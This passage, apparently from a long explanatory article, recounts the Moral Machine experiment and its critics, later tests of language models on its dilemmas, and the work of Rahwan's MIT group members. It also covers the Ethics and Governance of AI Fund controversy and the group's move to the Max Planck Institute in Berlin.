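The team compared the results with the rules that a German ethics commission had drawn up for automated driving in 2017. Both put human life above animal life. The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and Awad and colleagues thought it useful for regulators to know that the public would strongly approve. But the commission prohibited any distinction by age, while visitors clearly preferred to save children. The team did not propose that regulators simply adopt the most popular answers, but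 it advised those who give children no special status to be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) wanted policy experts rather than referendums to settle ethical trade-offs, using public preferences as information and sometimes as a tie-breaker. They also stated that the website's data are not enough on their own to guide the programming of cars.

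Critics still had some reason to see the project as a step towards programming cars by majority vote. The *Nature* paper called the three strongest preferences possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, and set out the goal of machines that would "unerringly follow" the moral preferences people settled on. Rahwan's own list of the project's publications, *Moral Machine*, includes a 2018 paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, which he wrote with Awad, Dsouza and others.

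### Are these the right questions?

Many early critics thought the dilemmas too far-fetched to matter. The team had based them on the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A machine learning researcher remarked that the problem "wasn't critical even for trolleys", and visitors asked why the car couldn't just stop.

In their 2020 article, Awad and colleagues replied that ordinary driving constantly involves milder versions of the same choice. A car between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one to the other whenever it moves sideways in its lane. If 80 passengers and 20 cyclists died in crashes with ordinary cars, one program might reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Either way, 20 people die, so somebody has to decide which division is fairer. This is a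 good argument for studying how to distribute risk. It gives less support to the website's data, since people who would save a child from certain death may not want every car to pass slightly closer to adults. The team acknowledged that its data don't solve the statistical problem and offered them as a starting point.

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques (2019) made a more basic objection in *Why the Moral Machine is a Monster*, a paper for the We Robot conference in April 2019. She called the results morally monstrous and blamed the design. In her view, the Moral Machine's questions are the wrong ones, and the choices are framed so that people are bound to answer badly. More visitors or a more representative sample would not fix these flaws.

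The 2020 article defends the design without mentioning Jaques. The team had left out options such as slowing down and stopping safely because visitors would have chosen them and avoided the hard decisions. Simple scenes also allow researchers to isolate the effect of each feature, which realistic crashes would not. These reasons explain why the questions suited an experiment on moral preferences, but they don't answer Jaques's objection, because people's answers to a misleading question are a poor guide to what cars should do, even when measured accurately.

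### Equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, tested a related objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They suspected that the Moral Machine had found preferences for unequal treatment because participants could not choose equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program driverless cars. About half had to choose which of two groups the car should save, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

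Among those who had to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% took it. Both can be true because a forced choice shows which option people prefer, but not whether they want a car to act on that preference. Someone who slightly prefers saving women but would much rather the car ignored gender gives the same answer as someone who thinks women's lives are worth more. Bigman and Gray pointed out that a forced choice between black and white people might reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

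In a reply to Bigman and Gray, published alongside their criticism in *Nature*, Awad and colleagues argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, for example by deciding according to the law. If enough people had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. They also objected that two of the options in Bigman and Gray's survey mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by at least 16 points on half of the questions. It remained high on several, including gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%).

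The team also released new data from sliders, one for each of the nine features, which visitors could adjust after their 13 dilemmas. The midpoint meant that the feature should make no difference. Responses from 585,531 people confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and pedestrians who crossed legally. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, although the same visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. The team conceded that this gap might reflect an implicit bias that people would not want cars to act on.

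The two sides agreed on more than their exchange suggests, since both found that most people, or at least the largest group, want cars to disregard gender, fitness and status. They disagreed mainly about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment, while Moral Machine visitors' slider settings clearly favoured the young. The format may explain part of this difference. Visitors reached the sliders after 13 rounds of deciding who should die, and each slider started at an estimate based on their own choices, though nearly everyone moved at least one. Bigman and Gray's samples also roughly matched the populations of the two countries they studied, which makes them a better guide to public opinion there.

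### The dilemmas as a test for language models

Researchers have since put the dilemmas to AI systems. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave between 5,000 and 10,000 of them to each of 75 language model versions and calculated the same nine effects. Takemoto then measured each version's distance from the human averages as the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences. A version that favoured the young by 19 points instead of 49, but matched people on the other eight effects, would be at a distance of 0.30.

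Larger models were closer to the human averages. A tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%, so halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones.

Takemoto noted that the measure reflects the preferences of the website's mostly Western visitors, not a universal moral standard. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, had already argued that moral dilemmas can't test whether an AI system is ethical. Philosophers use dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories, so the dilemmas have no agreed answers to mark a system against. The human averages also include the preference for people of higher status. Other things being equal, a model that treated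 executives and homeless people alike would therefore count as further from human values, even though visitors most often chose equal treatment on the sliders.

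## Who worked in the group, and what happened when Rahwan left?

Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, who built the Moral Machine, both came to MIT from Masdar. Awad earned his first degree in Syria and finished a doctorate at Masdar in 2015. According to MIT Media Lab's *Edmond Awad*, he received a master's degree from MIT in 2017 and was a postdoctoral researcher from 2017 to 2019, so he was still a master's student when he led the design of the Moral Machine website in 2016. He also helped create MyGoodness, a website with dilemmas about giving to charity. It has collected more than three million answers, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute.

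Dsouza had been a research engineer in several Masdar laboratories, including Rahwan's, and had co-written papers on the Tag Challenge. At MIT he was a research assistant and earned a master's degree. He and Awad also worked with Sydney Levine, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, to study whom people blame when an automated car harms someone. Their main finding is the title of their 2019 paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. If the public reacts this way to real crashes, manufacturers may feel too little pressure to fix faulty software.

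The MIT Media Lab's roster also lists Pinar Yanardag, Niccolo Pescetelli, Lijun Sun and Andres Abeliuk as postdoctoral researchers. Ziv Epstein, Judy Hanwen Shen and Bjarke Felbo worked on TuringBox, the group's platform for studying algorithms. Pai-Ju Chang, a visiting scientist, helped Awad and Dsouza develop the Moral Machine, according to credits published by Ars Electronica, an Austrian organisation for art and technology.

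Abdullah Almaatouq, who studies collective intelligence, was at the Media Lab in the same years but belonged to Alex Pentland's Human Dynamics group. Pentland also chaired his doctoral committee. The CV in MIT Sloan's *Abdullah Almaatouq* (2021) lists no joint paper with Rahwan.

### Jobs, climate and public art

Morgan Frank studied how automation affects work. His paper *Small cities face greater impact from automation* (2017) compared the expected impact of automation in metropolitan areas across the United States. For each area, this was calculated by multiplying the share of workers in each occupation by an estimate of how likely that occupation was to be automated, then adding up the results. If 60% of a town's workers have jobs with a 90% chance of automation and the other 40% have jobs with a 20% chance, the town's expected impact is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%.

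Large cities tended to score lower because they have more managers and technical specialists, whose jobs the estimates treated as hard to automate. Dallas–Fort Worth scored 61.55%, compared with 62.10% for Johnstown, Pennsylvania, and 62.34% for Cheyenne, Wyoming. But Cumberland, a small city in Maryland, scored slightly lower than Dallas, at 61.52%. Scores differ by only about one percentage point between Boise, ranked 101st, and Cheyenne, ranked 137th. City size is therefore a poor guide to a particular town's score. The estimates also predate large language models, which can do some of the technical and office work that lowered large cities' scores.

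Frank also worked with Cebrian and Rahwan on how AI research and other fields cite each other. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that modern AI papers refer mostly to mathematics and computer science, and that social scientists cite AI research less than its rapid growth would suggest. The proposal for a science of machine behaviour, published two months later, was an attempt to bring those fields together.

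Nick Obradovich joined the group as a research scientist after a doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, and a postdoctoral position at Harvard. He used large data sets to study how weather affects human behavior, including sleep, mood and physical activity. One of his projects with the group, which rahwan.me's *Societal Impact of Climate Change* dates to 2017–2019, examined police officers and food safety inspectors. Both did less in hot weather, when the risks they were supposed to control were highest. A warmer climate could therefore weaken public services as well as increase demand for them. However, the effect of a hot day is an imperfect guide to the effect of a hotter climate, since cities have decades to adjust working hours or install air conditioning.

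This research is very different from crowdsourcing, but it fits the group's interest in how societies govern themselves. It also used the methods the group had listed at the start, especially the analysis of large data sets.

Manuel Cebrian returned to MIT as a research scientist after five years at an Australian government research agency in Melbourne. Abeliuk, then a doctoral student, had met him in Australia. Cebrian was known for his work on the balloon hunt and other crowdsourcing contests, and at MIT he also began working on public art projects about artificial intelligence.

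The best known was Norman, which he made with Yanardag and Rahwan and which the MIT Media Lab presented as the "world's first psychopath AI". The team took a program that writes captions for pictures, trained it on captions from an online forum about death, and then showed it inkblots. Norman described violent deaths where an ordinary captioning program described harmless scenes. The project was meant to show that the data used to train an algorithm can matter as much as the algorithm. The example was easy to grasp because it was exaggerated. Nobody would choose such data for a useful product, and biased training data is usually much harder to notice.

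Several other projects invited the public to try out a program:

- Shelley wrote horror stories together with people on Twitter.
- Deep Angel erased objects from photographs.
- Deep Empathy showed what a viewer's city might look like after a disaster.

Cebrian and Rahwan also commissioned work such as Aubrey Simonson's Nostalgia Box, which used deep learning to turn people's memories into images. Obradovich studied whether people can recognise images and other media that AI has altered.

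### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

Part of the money for this work came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which was set up in 2017. It began with $27 million from the Knight Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network (the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar), LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Jim Pallotta. The Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society were its founding academic institutions. A small board of leaders from the participating foundations and institutions was to govern the fund.

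The fund was meant to support research on what society expects of AI, how machines could learn ethical and legal norms from data, and how AI would affect the labour market. Rahwan's group was already working on such questions, and MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* named it as an example. In the same announcement, Rahwan called for "something that puts our entire society in the control loop" of automated systems.

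Ars Electronica's credits list the fund as a supporter of the Moral Machine but give no amount. The website had been online since June 2016, so the fund can't have paid for its launch.

In December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the Media Lab, accused the fund of helping the technology industry avoid regulation. Ochigame had spent 14 months in an AI ethics group under Joi Ito, then the Lab's director, who financed projects through the fund. *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), which made the accusation in The Intercept, begins with three ways governments can treat a controversial technology. They can leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict or ban its use.

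Companies prefer either of the first two. Ochigame argued that academic work on "ethical AI" helped them by focusing on principles and on reducing bias in systems, which suggests that the systems are acceptable once corrected. For example, San Francisco and three other cities had banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws requiring tests for bias.

Ochigame pointed out that the fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI, and that most of the money came from Omidyar and Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. The fund also sponsored a conference on fairness in computing alongside Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and companies often cited research the fund had supported.

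The most detailed evidence concerned a different organisation, the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies had founded in 2016 and which the Media Lab had joined. In late 2018, the Partnership was preparing a statement on a California law that would expand the use of algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether. They objected that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve, and urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito agreed with some of this and complained to a hedge fund manager that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Lab stayed in the Partnership.

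These emails support the claim that an industry-led body softened academic criticism, but they are weaker evidence against the fund. During the dispute, Ochigame had told Ito that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individual donors should be enough for the Lab to take a bold position. This argument assumes that the money left the Lab free to oppose the industry, even if Ito didn't use that freedom.

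The article doesn't mention Rahwan's group or the Moral Machine, though parts of its argument could apply to them. The Moral Machine was about how driverless cars should behave in a crash, not whether they should be on the road. Manufacturers could welcome the *Science* paper's warning against a law that made cars minimise casualties. But both appeared in 2016, before the fund existed, so its money can't explain their conclusions. At most, funders may have favoured research that already suited the industry. Rahwan's proposal for outside auditors would also have subjected companies to more scrutiny than voluntary principles do.

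Ito did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Ochigame acknowledged that some research on AI ethics was useful. The Intercept disclosed that it, too, received money from Omidyar. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), an academic collection on the ethics of AI, reprinted the article.

### The move to Berlin

By the time Ochigame's article appeared, Rahwan had left for Germany. Early in 2019, while he was considering an offer from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, he brought Cebrian and two other MIT colleagues to visit, a member of the institute's staff recalled in Online Tribute's *Manuel Cebrian* (2026). On 16 April, the institute announced that he would head a new Center for Humans and Machines. The institute's managing director, Ulman Lindenberger, said in its *New Director* that digitisation sets new tasks for individuals and society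 and that Rahwan's research would help master them.

The Berlin centre began in July 2019, and Rahwan moved that summer. By 28 August, Quanta Magazine was describing him as the centre's founder and director. Four months after the Berlin announcement, on 15 August, Ito published an apology for taking money from the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He resigned from the Media Lab in September.

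Rahwan remained an associate professor at MIT until June 2020, according to his biography on MIT's website. The MIT Media Lab now describes Scalable Cooperation as "no longer active" but gives no closing date. The group most likely closed in mid-2020, when Rahwan's professorship ended, because a Media Lab group depends on the professor who leads it.

Several members followed Rahwan. Cebrian helped set up the Berlin centre and led its research group on digital mobilisation, a subject he had worked on since the balloon hunt. He later returned to Madrid, where he worked at Carlos III University and then as a senior scientist at the Spanish National Research Council. He died on 31 March 2026, aged 45. The next day, *Nature* published a paper he had worked on with José Hernández-Orallo, a collaborator since 2023.

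Obradovich became a senior research scientist and principal investigator in Berlin and continued to work on climate and AI, according to MIT Media Lab's *Nick Obradovich*. He has since become chief scientist for environmental mental health at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research in Oklahoma. Dsouza still works at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where he studies misinformation and covert influence campaigns, tactics of which the sabotage during the Tag Challenge was an early example.

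Awad took a post at the University of Exeter in England, where he is now a senior lecturer in economics and data science. He is also a research associate at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which studies practical ethics, and an associate research scientist at the Max Planck institute. Frank went to the University of Pittsburgh. Rahwan is now managing director of the Max Planck institute and still directs his centre there.

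Two of the group's projects appear to have stayed at MIT. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* and *AI Ethics and Governance* both state that the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values is continuing the work. The AI Ethics and Governance project was meant to support social scientists, philosophers and lawyers who wanted to influence how people design and use AI, and had organised a symposium with industry leaders in April 2016.

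The Dalai Lama Center is a think tank at MIT headed by the Buddhist monk Tenzin Priyadarshi, who also directed the Media Lab's Ethics Initiative, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Tenzin Priyadarshi*. The Lab had listed Rahwan under both Ethics and Scalable Cooperation, and other Ethics Initiative projects have the same note about the Dalai Lama Center. The two projects may therefore have moved to the center because they belonged to Priyadarshi's initiative, rather than because Rahwan handed them over. Rahwan continued his own research on driverless cars in Berlin.

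### What the Berlin centre took over

The centre's mission is to understand, anticipate and shape the disruptions that digital media and AI cause. This closely follows the mission that the MIT group advertised in 2018. The centre's first research report, *Humans and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, covers 2019 to 2023 and includes research that members had done at MIT.

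The Berlin centre employs computer scientists, behavioural scientists, and specialists in physics and mathematical modelling. The computer scientists mostly build the systems that the others study and the tools for measuring them, and new computational methods are a by-product. The MIT group had often worked this way, for example when it built a website to collect moral judgments. But its first mission had been to design new ways of cooperating, whereas the Berlin centre puts more emphasis on studying how people and machines affect each other.

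The main idea guiding the centre's research is machine behaviour, which it extends to how people perceive and judge machines. Another is "superminds", the MIT management scholar Thomas Malone's term for groups of people whose institutions, communication technology and AI make them more capable. The centre expects future progress to depend on competition between such groups. This is close to the MIT group's original motto about how society organises and governs itself, except that it includes AI from the start.

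The third idea is "science fiction science", which Rahwan set out in *Nature* with Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon, with whom he had conceived the Moral Machine. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes predicting the social effects of a technology with experiments, rather than the usual scenarios and expert opinions. Researchers simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet, assign participants to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do. Ideally, governments would learn about a problem while they could still change the technology or regulate it.

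To test whether people would accept an AI judge, researchers could give some participants a mock hearing with a human judge and others one with an AI judge, keeping the case and the verdict the same. Any difference in how fair participants find the verdict would then come from the judge.

The Moral Machine fits this description, since it collected judgments about fully driverless cars before they were common. The centre's report also counts the early crowdsourcing research as an example, although that work didn't simulate anything. Nobody knew whether social media could mobilise thousands of people within hours, so researchers had to try it before they could study it.

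Rahwan and colleagues acknowledged that many experimental scientists may avoid the method because its validity is hard to defend. Participants may misjudge how they would react to something they have never used, as in the 2015 surveys about buying driverless cars. Immersive simulations could reduce this problem but not remove it, because people's attitudes may change once a technology is part of daily life. Rahwan's project page, *Science Fiction Science* (rahwan.me), therefore also calls for guidelines on which questions suit the method, and for clearer reporting of uncertainty so that policy debates don't rely on figures that look more exact than they are.

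The centre has also applied behavioural experiments to technology that people already use. A 2025 paper in *Nature*, supervised by Bonnefon and Rahwan, found that people can become more dishonest when they delegate a task to AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 2* cites the study as an example of its approach. In May 2026, the centre hosted a seminar on whether large language models' decision-making resembles human psychology.
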